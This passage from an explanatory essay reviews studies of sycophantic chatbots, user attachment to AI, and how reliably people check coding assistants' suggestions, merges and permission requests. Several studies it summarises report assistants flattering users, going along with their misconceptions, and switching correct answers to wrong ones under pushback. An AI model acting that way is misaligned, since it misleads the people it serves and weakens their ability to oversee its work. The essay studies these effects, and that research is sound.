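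The increase in trust was measured against a chatbot that told people they were in the wrong, and would probably have been smaller against a neutral one. A companion experiment, in which 804 people read about invented conflicts, also varied how friendly the chatbot sounded. The chatbot's agreement affected how far participants thought they were in the right, but its friendliness did not. Agreement and a friendly tone are therefore worth separating, even though both can make a chatbot pleasant to use.

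At work, people more often want a correct answer than moral support. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025), 24 students debugged two machine-learning programs, each with four planted faults. Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was not significantly above zero.

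The students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. Neither flattery nor much worse advice changed how much students trusted the chatbot in this study. The results exaggerate the effect of a typical assistant, because another model, which had the solutions, gave both chatbots a description of each student's misconceptions. One chatbot was free to correct them, while the other was instructed to go along with them. The poor results therefore come from bad advice as well as poor checking, and the study does not show how much each contributed.

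People may like flattery for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of personal advice. Most participants who could choose a response style preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. This preference is closer to affective trust than to a judgment of competence. The studies did not test whether it also makes people check the AI's answers less.

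### How far the results apply to released assistants

Most of the models in the *Nature* study were much weaker than today's assistants, and the researchers changed them with a fairly simple form of training. Companies use more elaborate methods and can test for lost accuracy before they release a model. The largest gaps also appeared when users expressed sadness or false beliefs alongside factual questions. Few people mention sadness when they ask an assistant to check a detail such as a version number. They are more likely to state a mistaken belief at work, because people often include their assumptions in a request.

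*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recently released models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in 500 conversations and found that they were still often sycophantic by default. Instructing the models to prioritize accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made seven of them significantly more likely to withhold reassurance when the user deserved it.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared the default version of GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the default version ended up right on 60% of questions, compared with 82% for the objective version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. All four did about equally well on a general knowledge test in which nobody argued with them, so a company that ran only that kind of test would see little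 difference between them.

This makes it risky to check an answer by challenging the assistant that gave it. If the writer repeatedly questions a correct command, the assistant may replace it with a wrong one. The people in the first Dutch experiment who asked the chatbot itself for confirmation relied on this kind of check.

Naveed and Fain also had 200 people discuss policy questions with the four versions. Participants trusted the objective version less than the default, by about half a point on a five-point scale, and found it less respectful. Making the default more sycophantic did not increase trust. Perhaps the default was already agreeable enough, or people dislike bluntness more than they enjoy extra praise. The instructions changed both agreement and tone, so the study cannot show which change lowered trust in the objective version.

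In a separate group, 198 people each used one version of the chatbot for feedback on emails they had written. The quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between versions. A flattering assistant may do little harm when the task is a short email that most adults can write unaided, but the students with faulty machine-learning programs depended much more on what the chatbot told them.

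### How the two effects combine

A reader of the finished guide sees only the mistakes that the assistant made and the writer missed:

undetected error rate = error rate × miss rate

No study has measured both the error rate and the miss rate (one minus recall) for the same warm assistant, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose a neutral assistant makes 50 errors in every 1,000 passages and the writer using it misses 40% of them. Her employer then switches to a warmer assistant, and both rates rise by a fifth, to 60 errors per 1,000 passages and 48% missed.

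| Undetected errors per 1,000 passages | Writer misses 40% | Writer misses 48% |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant makes 50 errors | 20 | 24 |
| Assistant makes 60 errors | 24 | 29 |

Each change alone increases undetected errors by 20%. Together they increase them by 44%, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. This is only slightly more than the 40% from adding the two effects, because both increases are small. If both rates doubled, undetected errors would quadruple, from 20 to 80.

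The formula assumes that the new errors are as easy to spot as the original ones. With a sycophantic assistant, they may be harder to spot, because many would repeat something the writer already believes. If she missed 48% of the 50 original errors but 90% of the 10 new ones, she would miss 24 + 9 = 33 errors, or 65% more than with the neutral assistant.

An employer may also replace an assistant with one that is both warmer and more accurate. If the new assistant makes 20 errors in 1,000 passages and the writer misses 60% of them, 12 errors get through, down from 20 with the old assistant.

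## Emotional attachment in real conversations and at work

Experimenters can't easily create a lasting bond, so researchers mostly study emotional attachment in people who already use AI. In the largest study of this kind, fewer than 1 in 300 conversations showed strong signs of attachment. Surveys of office workers give much higher figures, partly because they cover milder things, such as using AI for friendship or enjoyment. Neither kind of study measures how many mistakes people miss.

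### Attachment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. They treated attachment as one of four factors that might increase this risk. The others were seeing the AI as an authority, depending on it to function day to day, and being in a vulnerable state, such as a personal crisis.

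To protect privacy, language models did most of the reading. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical requests. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining conversations on four-level scales. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives approximate frequencies for each level:

| Attachment | What the model looked for | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
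| None | A functional relationship focused on the task | About 99 in 100 |
| Mild | Comfortable, positive attachment and pleasant routines | 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | Strong attachment that takes the place of a relationship ("you understand me better than anyone") | 1 in 450 to 500 |
| Severe | Strong attachment that has become part of the user's identity ("I don't know who I am without you") | 1 in 1,200 |

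If the technical writer who nicknamed her assistant mentioned her fondness for it at all, the conversation would probably be rated mild. Most of the 4,150 conversations rated moderate or severe were unlike hers. People most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and many others treated it as a romantic partner. Most were attached to the AI itself rather than to a character they had invented for it.

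These frequencies are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test. On a four-level scale, a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases. Even a low error rate matters when a category is rare. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,400 conversations as severe, half of its severe ratings would be false positives.

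The figures are also shares of conversations, not users. If severely attached users chat as often as everyone else but reveal their attachment in only one conversation in 20, a rate of 1 in 1,200 conversations would mean that about 1 in 60 users is severely attached. If they chat ten times as often and reveal it in every conversation, the same rate would mean about 1 in 12,000 users.

### Distorted beliefs and satisfied users

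Disempowerment potential was generally more common in conversations that showed more attachment, although the pattern was less regular than for dependence or vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user adopting a false belief or regretting a message Claude had drafted. Among conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential, these signs were more common when attachment was greater. They were most strongly associated with attachment and with seeing the AI as an authority.

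Such signs were rare. About 0.048% of all conversations suggested that someone had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% suggested that someone had acted against their own values. In some of the latter conversations, people had sent a partner or relative messages written by Claude and then felt that the words weren't their own.

Many people handed over decisions without showing much attachment. The researchers found 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort people's actions, usually because the user had asked Claude to make personal decisions or write personal messages. Even if all 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe attachment were among these, more than two-thirds of the 13,172 would have shown mild attachment or none.

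In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of "thumbs up" ratings than average. When users seemed to have acted against their values, ratings were below average, often because the users regretted what they had done. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief gave above-average ratings, perhaps because they didn't know it was false.

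User ratings are therefore a poor way to find errors. Similarly, most of the students who debugged programs with a sycophantic chatbot noticed no difference between it and a much more useful one. However, Sharma and colleagues' comparison concerns conversations with disempowerment potential, not conversations with attached users. People who choose to rate a conversation may also differ from those who don't.

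### Software and office work

Disempowerment potential was much less common in conversations about work than in those about personal life. Anthropic's charts give these approximate figures:

| Subject | Share of all conversations | Share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential |
|---|---|---|
| Software development | 40% | Near 0% |
| Education and career | 38% | Under 1% |
| Business and finance | 26% | 1.2% |
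| Science and technology | 17% | Under 1% |
| Legal and government | Under 8% | 3% |
| Healthcare and wellness | Under 8% | 5.6% |
| Society and culture | Under 8% | 6.2% |
| Relationships and lifestyle | Under 8% | 9.5% |

The shares in the middle column add up to more than 100%, so some conversations must cover more than one subject. In their text, Sharma and colleagues give slightly lower rates for the last three subjects, about 5%, 5% and 8%.

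A low rate can still produce many cases when a subject is common. Business and finance accounts for about 390,000 of the 1.5 million conversations, so a rate of 1.2% gives about 4,700 cases. Relationships and lifestyle has at most about 11,400. Some of the business conversations may be about relationships, such as a dispute with a colleague.

These rates measure disempowerment potential, not attachment, and the main analysis does not break attachment down by subject. It is reasonable to guess that strong attachment is also rarer in work conversations, since people who showed it mostly treated Claude as a therapist or partner. But the near-zero figure for software does not show that programmers are not attached to their assistants. The first model removed purely technical conversations before anyone looked for attachment, so a programmer who is fond of Claude but talks to it only about code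 would not appear in the results.

The sample was also limited to consumer use of Claude.ai, so it probably leaves out many people who use Claude through an employer's account.

### Why the conversations cannot show whether attachment causes missed errors

The link between attachment and distorted beliefs has several possible explanations. Attachment may make people less critical. Sharma and colleagues suggest, for example, that an attached user might put pleasing the AI ahead of their own interests, which is similar to being reluctant to contradict it. The distortion may also come first, if an assistant wins someone's affection by confirming their false beliefs. Or a personal crisis could make someone both more attached and easier to mislead.

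The method could also produce part of the link between attachment and distortion. Longer conversations have more room for signs of both. The same model rated attachment and distortion, so a dramatic declaration of love might have led it to rate distortion higher.

Even a causal link would not show how many errors people miss. The study counts neither the errors Claude made nor the ones users caught, so it cannot measure recall. The conversation would not show that the technical writer had pasted a command into a terminal, seen it fail and corrected it herself, or that she had published a wrong version number and never found out.

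The kinds of judgment also differ. Deciding whether a partner is "toxic" involves values and other people's motives, while the question of whether a command is wrong usually has a definite answer. Someone who defers to Claude about a partner may still test a command it suggests.

### How workers describe their relationship with AI

Surveys suggest that many workers use AI for more than finishing tasks. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI is my best friend in my work'* describes a survey by Constance Noonan Hadley and Sarah Wright of 1,545 US knowledge workers who regularly used AI. Of these, 74% used it for some form of personal or social support, most commonly career advice (64%) and personal growth (54%), neither of which requires any fondness for the AI. Half used it for friendship and enjoyment, and 35% for emotional support. To describe AI, 28% chose humanlike terms such as "teammate", "friend"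 or "personal assistant".

CXM's *37% of Employees Now Turn to AI for Companionship at Work* takes its figure from research by the software company Workday among 2,150 employees who use AI. In another survey, reported by Fortune (2025), 99% of workers expressed interest in having a chatbot as a friend or companion in their job. This result cannot show which workers are attached, because almost all of them gave the same answer and being interested in a companion is different from having one.

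People can also use AI for support without doing so often. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which about 25% of US users had turned to AI for emotional support, and AI companies' reports that only about 3% of conversations involve it. They argue that such support often begins by accident, such as when a worker asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about a colleague.

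The same paper describes a 28-day experiment that tests part of this idea. The researchers assigned 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for five minutes a day about personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. Among those who discussed personal matters, the preference for talking to an AI about personal issues rose by 11.6%, and the preference for talking to a human fell by 10.3%. Preferences barely changed among those who discussed non-personal matters. If office work is similar, drafting and checking documents may do little to create a bond unless the conversation turns personal. But five minutes a day for a month is much less contact than many workers have with an assistant, and a preference for confiding in an AI is not the same as attachment to it.

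*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports interviews in which some workers rejected the idea of AI as a friend. One wanted comfort from AI when sad but something different when solving a problem.

Workers may also be more attached to a routine than to the assistant. Rada's *When Digital Companions Join the Workday* draws on qualitative research with employees who used AI to plan their day, rehearse difficult conversations or calm down. One financial analyst felt disoriented when her company temporarily restricted access to the tool she used each morning, but perhaps any tool that answered the same morning prompt would have worked as well for her. Rada found that employees valued predictability. One engineering team stopped using a tool after its interface and access rules suddenly changed.

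Psychologists have more specific criteria for attachment. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarizes a May 2026 paper in which Julian De Freitas applies four of them to companion apps:

- staying close to the attachment figure
- feeling distress when it is unavailable
- turning to it for comfort under stress
- drawing enough security from it to explore the world independently

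He argues that users of such apps show all four. In one study he cites, users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships.

The first two signs are weak evidence of attachment in an office. The technical writer might use her assistant all day and become upset when it stops working, but the same could be true of her email. Turning to the assistant for comfort after a bad meeting would be stronger evidence.

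De Freitas also argues that companion apps can make users feel responsible for the AI's feelings. If a work assistant did this, users might hesitate to correct it. But he is describing companions that act as though they have emotions, and an ordinary office assistant gives its users less reason to feel responsible.

### Dependence among software engineers

de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, surveyed 119 software practitioners in 17 countries about their use of language models. For most of the ten questions on addiction-related behavior, more than half of participants chose "often" or "very often". These questions covered feeling restless or irritable without a language model, and failing to cut down on its use.

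The participants' own descriptions were much milder. The researchers asked them what would happen if they arrived at work without access to these tools, and 45 said their work would be slower or harder. Another 35 expected little or no effect, and one said they would switch to Google and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Only a few mentioned feelings, using words such as "annoying" or "draining". De Souza Santos and colleagues conclude that most of the dependence was practical, not compulsive.

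The two sets of answers may differ because the questions were leading. Someone who reads ten questions about urges, irritability and failed attempts to stop may start to interpret ordinary annoyance in those terms. But people may also leave out embarrassing feelings when they describe their work in their own words. Neither set of answers measures emotional attachment very well, because people can be irritable when they don't have a tool, even if they don't like it.

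Most participants said they would not be comfortable putting AI-written code into production without human review. But about half often consulted a language model before documentation or colleagues, and a clear majority said they often ignored coworkers or meetings and trusted a language model to complete their tasks. So people can say they are careful with a model's output while using few other sources that might contradict it. The survey did not test whether participants found errors when they reviewed code.

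### Loneliness and the missing second reader

Lonely workers might be more likely to become attached to an assistant, but the evidence on loneliness is indirect. In *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, Bather, Cuevas and colleagues (2026) analyzed a nationally representative survey of 6,238 employed US adults and counted how many of 11 kinds of work task each person had used AI for. People whose count was one standard deviation higher were 13% more likely to feel lonely at least sometimes (95% confidence interval 2% to 25%). Of all respondents, 26.4% felt lonely, so the difference is about three percentage points.

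This association appeared only after the researchers adjusted for factors such as income and education. People who used AI for more tasks were also slightly more satisfied with their lives. The researchers surveyed people only once, so they cannot tell whether using AI makes people lonely or lonely people use more AI.

In *No Person Is an Island* (2023), Tang, Koopman and colleagues proposed that working with AI leaves people short of social contact. Some respond by seeking out and helping their coworkers, while others feel lonely, sleep badly and drink more after work. Four studies with 794 participants generally supported these predictions. The researchers also expected stronger effects in people with high attachment anxiety, who want close relationships but worry about being abandoned. This trait affects relationships with people, and someone who has it is not necessarily attached to an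 AI. The theory assumes that most AI treats everyone in much the same way, which is no longer true of chatbots that remember their users.

In Hadley and Wright's survey, 52% of workers felt moderately or highly lonely at work, but only 12% said AI made them feel less lonely. Some employers now use AI to monitor workers' emotions and offer them support. Nelson Phillips and Fares Ahmad of UC Santa Barbara ask whether these systems can give workers the support they need, and who is responsible if one malfunctions. A worker who relied on one for comfort would not necessarily check another assistant's drafts less carefully.

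AI could lead to more missed errors simply by replacing conversations with colleagues. Axios' *AI is making the workplace lonelier* (2025) quotes an Anthropic employee who likes working with people and finds it sad to "need" them less. Hadley told Canadian HR Reporter that she no longer contacts colleagues or experts in many situations where she once would have.

Suppose the technical writer misses 40% of the errors in her assistant's drafts, and a colleague who reads them after her catches half of those. Customers then see 20% of the errors. If she stops asking the colleague, they see 40%, even though she checks as carefully as before and may feel no attachment to the assistant.

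### No direct test

A search of journal articles, preprints, workplace surveys and news reports found no study that measured both how much rapport professionals felt with an AI assistant and how many of its errors they caught. Several studies measured one of these, or something similar:

| Study | Participants | Feelings or attitudes measured | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude users | Signs of attachment in conversations | Not counted |
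| de Souza Santos and colleagues | Software practitioners | Restlessness and irritability without AI | Not counted |
| Pineda and colleagues | People inspecting pipe fittings beside a robot | Rapport with the robot | Not counted |
| Yazan and colleagues | People answering quiz questions | Trust in chatbots and the chatbot's perceived warmth | Agreement with wrong answers |

The experiment with ALEX-3 has the opposite gap, since it counted errors but did not measure feelings.

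Yazan and colleagues came closer, but their participants were not reviewing their own professional work, had no established relationship with the chatbot, and reported their trust only after finishing the task. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) addresses the timing problem by testing whether the trust people report after one decision predicts whether they accept the AI's advice on the next. But it still measures trust in the AI's help, which a person can have without liking the assistant.

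Pineda and colleagues did not count the faulty fittings that people missed. Even if they had, people spent only a single short session with the robot, which is enough time to build rapport but hardly enough to become attached.

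## What programmers accept from coding assistants

Companies that make coding assistants have recorded millions of decisions to accept or refuse the assistants' work. If people check an assistant less because they are fond of it, these records might show higher acceptance rates, although an acceptance rate alone is a poor measure of how carefully they check. "Acceptance" has also come to cover three different decisions: taking a suggested piece of code, merging a change that an agent wrote, and letting an agent carry out an action.

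### Taking a suggestion

Early assistants such as GitHub Copilot suggested code to the programmer as she typed, and she could press a key to insert it. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) matched usage records with survey answers from 2,047 Copilot users. Users accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw. The researchers all worked at GitHub, which makes Copilot.

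Programmers did much of their checking after accepting a suggestion. Over four weeks, the average user accepted 504 suggestions. Ten minutes after accepting them, the user had left 241 unchanged, made limited edits to 141, and heavily rewritten or deleted 122. A programmer who accepts readily and then edits may therefore be as careful as one who reads each suggestion first, even though her acceptance rate is higher.

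The acceptance rate also depends on whether a company counts suggestions or lines of code. According to *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), developers at ZoomInfo accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions but only 20% of the lines it suggested, probably because they rejected long suggestions more often. Ziegler and colleagues warn that a company could raise its acceptance rate just by cutting every suggestion in half.

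US users accepted more suggestions at weekends (23.5%) than during working hours (21.2%), but the day itself mattered very little. People who normally programmed on weekdays accepted fewer suggestions when they worked at a weekend, so the difference seems to have more to do with who was programming, and perhaps what they were working on, than with how relaxed they were. An effect of relaxation would have been relevant here because rapport with an assistant might relax programmers' attention in a similar way.

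*Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) reports that Copilot users' acceptance rate was still rising after six months, and attributes this to learning. Users may have learned which tasks suited the tool, but they may also have begun to read its suggestions less carefully, which would also raise the rate.

GitHub's researchers valued the acceptance rate because it predicted how productive users felt, although the correlation was only 0.24. But that feeling can be misleading. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) describes a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools, but estimated that the tools had cut their time by 20%. The trial was small and the tools are now old, so it is weak evidence of how fast people work with today's agents, but it does show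 that experienced programmers can be wrong about whether an assistant is helping them.

### Merging an agent's change

A coding agent can write a whole change and submit it as a pull request, a proposal that people can review before merging it into the project. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate, based on more than 120,000 projects, that 22% to 29% used coding agents in February 2026.

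Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, examined 9,428 agent pull requests that developers had merged or rejected in 489 popular Python projects. Developers merged 7,293 of them, or 77%. The data end in November 2025, so this figure describes older agents.

The rise from 27% to 77% does not mean programmers became three times as trusting. Copilot offered suggestions unasked, whereas programmers usually ask an agent for a particular change. They may also have corrected the agent's work several times before anyone else saw the pull request. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) notes that many agent pull requests come from the accounts of developers who often work on the project.

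A merge is also weak evidence that anyone read the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues in which most AI-generated pull requests received no human review. In another study, which Farrag summarizes, people intervened in a smaller share of agent pull requests than of human ones. But light review is not limited to AI code, since the typical pull request had no comments on specific lines, whether an agent or a person had written it.

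Similarly, a rejection does not show that a reviewer found a mistake. Farrag cites an analysis which found that agent pull requests were rejected mainly because reviewers had abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or automated builds or tests had failed. *Merged, Not Measured* cites another group of researchers, who inspected 717 closed agent pull requests and found no visible reason for 33% of the rejections.

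Some comparisons suggest that developers do not accept agents' work without scrutiny. Watanabe and colleagues, whose work Farrag describes, found that pull requests created with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were merged less often than those the same developers had written themselves for the same projects. However, the difference may also arise because developers are more willing to abandon changes that took little effort to produce.

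Whether a 77% merge rate is too high depends on the quality of the merged code. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent changes with 2,275 merged human changes and found that the agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely. This is evidence that accepting them was often reasonable. But the agents mostly did repetitive, well-structured tasks, and the comparison could count only bugs that someone had found.

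### Approving an agent's action

Agents also run commands, open files and connect to other services while they work, and some of these actions leave no trace in the finished code. By default, Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approved 97% of these requests. The company concluded that many users were approving them by reflex.

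The 97% figure cannot establish this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were sound. Suppose that the technical writer's assistant makes 1,000 requests while it tests her installation guide, and that she ought to refuse 30 of them. Three very different reviewers could all have the same approval rate:

| Reviewer | Unsound requests refused (of 30) | Sound requests refused (of 970) | Approval rate | Recall |
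|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 30 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
| Catches half of the unsound requests | 15 | 15 | 97% | 50% |
| Refuses 30 requests at random | 1 | 29 | 97% | 3% |

We can tell these reviewers apart only if we know which requests were unsound. Anthropic ran such a test with paid reviewers. Most missed a planted dangerous command, and misses were more common late in a session, although the reviewers were not working on their own projects.

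The 97% approval rate also leaves out many actions that users were never asked to approve. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about certain commands. If they did this mainly for safe commands, the remaining requests were riskier than average, which makes that rate more worrying. But if the least careful users switched off all requests, the remaining approvals came from more careful users.

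Checking every request may not be worthwhile either. Suppose that 3% of requests are unsound, that the writer would spot an unsound one six times in ten if she read it, and that reading takes ten seconds. Reading then pays only if the average unsound request would cost her more than about nine minutes:

10 seconds / (0.03 × 0.6) ≈ 556 seconds

Opening the wrong file does much less harm than deleting a customer database. Sensible users would therefore skim routine requests for approval and carefully read those that could do lasting damage. An overall approval rate does not show whether users do this.

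Users treated plans very differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than individual actions. That may be true, but people also reject plans because they prefer something else. The writer might turn down a workable plan because she wants the chapters in a different order, but she is unlikely to care which command lists the files in a folder.

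Another Anthropic report, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), supports this explanation. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. They may reject more plans simply because they have more opinions about them.

Users rejected 39% of plans, which is hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to contradict the assistant. If they approved commands because refusing felt rude, they should have hesitated to reject plans too. Habit better explains careless approval of commands, since the requests are frequent, similar and usually harmless.

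Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. In its August post, it announced that an automated check would replace most permission requests by default, and promoted this as safer than asking users. Evidence that people check badly helps Anthropic sell that change, and the company chose which of its own figures to publish. The figures may still be right, but the claim that people approve by reflex needs support from researchers with no commercial interest in it.

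### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers mixed evidence on whether familiarity makes people careless about supervising their agents. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does before it stops, for example because it has finished or to ask a question.

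Anthropic interprets the fall in manual approvals as a change in how users supervise Claude. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, the fall would not mean that experienced users are less vigilant.

However, some of the rise in interruptions would happen without any extra vigilance. A user who receives permission requests can stop Claude by refusing one, but a user who has turned them off has to interrupt. How much of the rise could this explain? Suppose that experienced and new users differ only in how often they turn on automatic approval, and that all sessions have the same number of turns. Interruptions would then rise from 5% to 9% of turns only if people interrupted 21% of turns with automatic approval and 1% without it:

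New users: 0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%

Experienced users: 0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%

Such a large gap seems unlikely, so experienced users probably differ in other ways too. They may watch more closely or give Claude longer tasks that leave more time to interrupt.

Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had the help they needed, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Claude classified these reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

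Interruption rates have the same main weakness as approval rates, which is that nobody knows how many turns needed an interruption. For example, something might go seriously wrong in 10% of a new user's turns and 20% of an experienced user's longer, more ambitious ones. Even if every interruption were justified, the experienced user, who interrupts nearly twice as often, would catch 45% of the problems, compared with 50% for the new user.

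The data also include different people at different stages, so the differences don't only reflect how individuals change. People who got poor results from Claude Code probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. The remaining users may approve more because the agent works well for their kind of task. Some may also have disliked the default settings from the start and changed them once they knew how.

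Claude Code also improved during this period. Among Anthropic's staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Some of this fall may therefore have been reasonable.

The user's knowledge matters too. In the larger set of sessions, Anthropic used Claude to rate how much each person seemed to know about the task. A novice's instruction typically led to about five actions by Claude, and an expert's to about 12. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. So people who delegated most per instruction also tended to get better results.

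Claude rated expertise partly by what people asked it to verify and whether they corrected it, so careful checkers were more likely to count as experts. Some of the experts' success could therefore come from their checking, so their success does not show that experts can safely check less.

### Insecure code and misplaced confidence

Security flaws are a good test of code review because insecure code often works until someone attacks it, so a programmer who only runs it may see nothing wrong.

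*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant they used is now several years old, so the security finding is a poor guide to how secure AI-written code is today. The overconfidence may be more lasting, since it concerns how people judge code they did not write.

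The experiment cannot separate the quality of the assistant's code from the quality of the checking, and it did not compare an assistant that people liked with one they didn't.

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them complete a programming task with an AI assistant. The instructions did not mention security, and only two of the 14 caught security problems that the task had not pointed out.

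One of these two noticed that the AI's code let any user change another user's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and it listed one he had not thought of. Only one of them, then, found a problem by reading the code. This result is more striking because the interview had just reminded all the participants about security. However, nothing was at stake, and one engineer said he was satisfied with the code for the study but would not have been at work.

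Two out of 14 can't be read as a recall rate because participants chose between different tasks and the AI wrote different code for each person, so the number of flaws available to find varied. The engineers who found problems came from different experience groups, and the researchers conclude that experience did not reliably predict performance. But with only two successes, the study could have detected only a very strong relationship.

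Several engineers described the AI as a junior colleague. One called it "slightly a junior engineer" and said, "I trust him, but not 100%". Engineers who expressed this mix of mild anthropomorphism and limited trust were more likely to describe careful reviewing. Yet they did not consistently ask the AI for secure code during the task, so in this study the attitude seemed to affect what they said about checking more than what they did. Treating an assistant as a colleague might make people more or less careful, depending on how good they think it is.

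### How developers say they check

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and asked separately about reviewing code and approving actions. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance.

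So a careful person may not be careful about everything. The researchers suggest that the form of the decision matters. A reviewer can study changed code as a list of additions and deletions and return to it later, but to answer a permission request she has to predict what an action will do, often while busy with something else. Developers who inspected lists of changes did look more closely at some risky actions, such as reading passwords and other secrets.

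Knowing of a problem did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The odds of often approving without close review were still about 2.8 times as high among those who knew of a problem (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). Perhaps some people knew of a problem because their own hasty approval had caused it.

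Approving a familiar, harmless action without close review may be sensible, so Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit rather than a mistake. Their data are self-reported, and they had to discard most of the 583 responses, many because people had answered too quickly. They may have removed some genuine answers or kept some careless ones.

People's confidence in their checking can also have little to do with how they check. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzed 506 accounts from researchers who used AI to write code in 2025. In 53% of the accounts, the researcher ran the code to see whether it worked. About 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person.

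The researchers who were most confident in their evaluation did not report more checks than the others, or noticeably different ones. Confidence in their own evaluation rose with confidence in the AI tool (a correlation of 0.33) and with confidence that they could do the task alone (0.30). Easy tasks are an unlikely explanation, because they would have raised both confidence in the tool and confidence in working alone, and those two were almost unrelated (0.02).

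Trust in a tool may therefore make people feel that they have checked its work well. This would be a problem for the technical writer, since the belief that led her to skim a draft could also reassure her that skimming was enough. But O'Brien and colleagues asked about the tool's ability, so they measured cognitive trust, not affection. They also had no record of which programs contained errors.

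Some programmers say they avoid the problem by choosing carefully which tasks they give to AI. For *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, who said they mainly used AI when they could check the result. One explained, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do". A programmer who follows this rule could have a high acceptance rate and still be careful, because she only asks for work she can judge.

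Not everyone in the larger group of researchers followed this rule. Those with less than about four years of programming experience tended to trust the AI more than themselves with the task. If they were right, they were using the AI for the work they would find hardest to check.

Developers seem to accept responsibility for the result, unlike the managers who assigned some of the responsibility for ALEX-3's documents to the AI. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) draws on the writings of four early adopters from 2025 and a 2026 survey of developers. Agents were doing much more of the work by 2026, but people were still accountable for it.

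Feeling responsible for code may not be enough to stop developers from approving it without fully understanding it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 46% of developers worried about having to answer for code that they did not fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Their obstacle was time, which feeling more responsible would not give them.

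### Separating fondness from experience, workload and reliability

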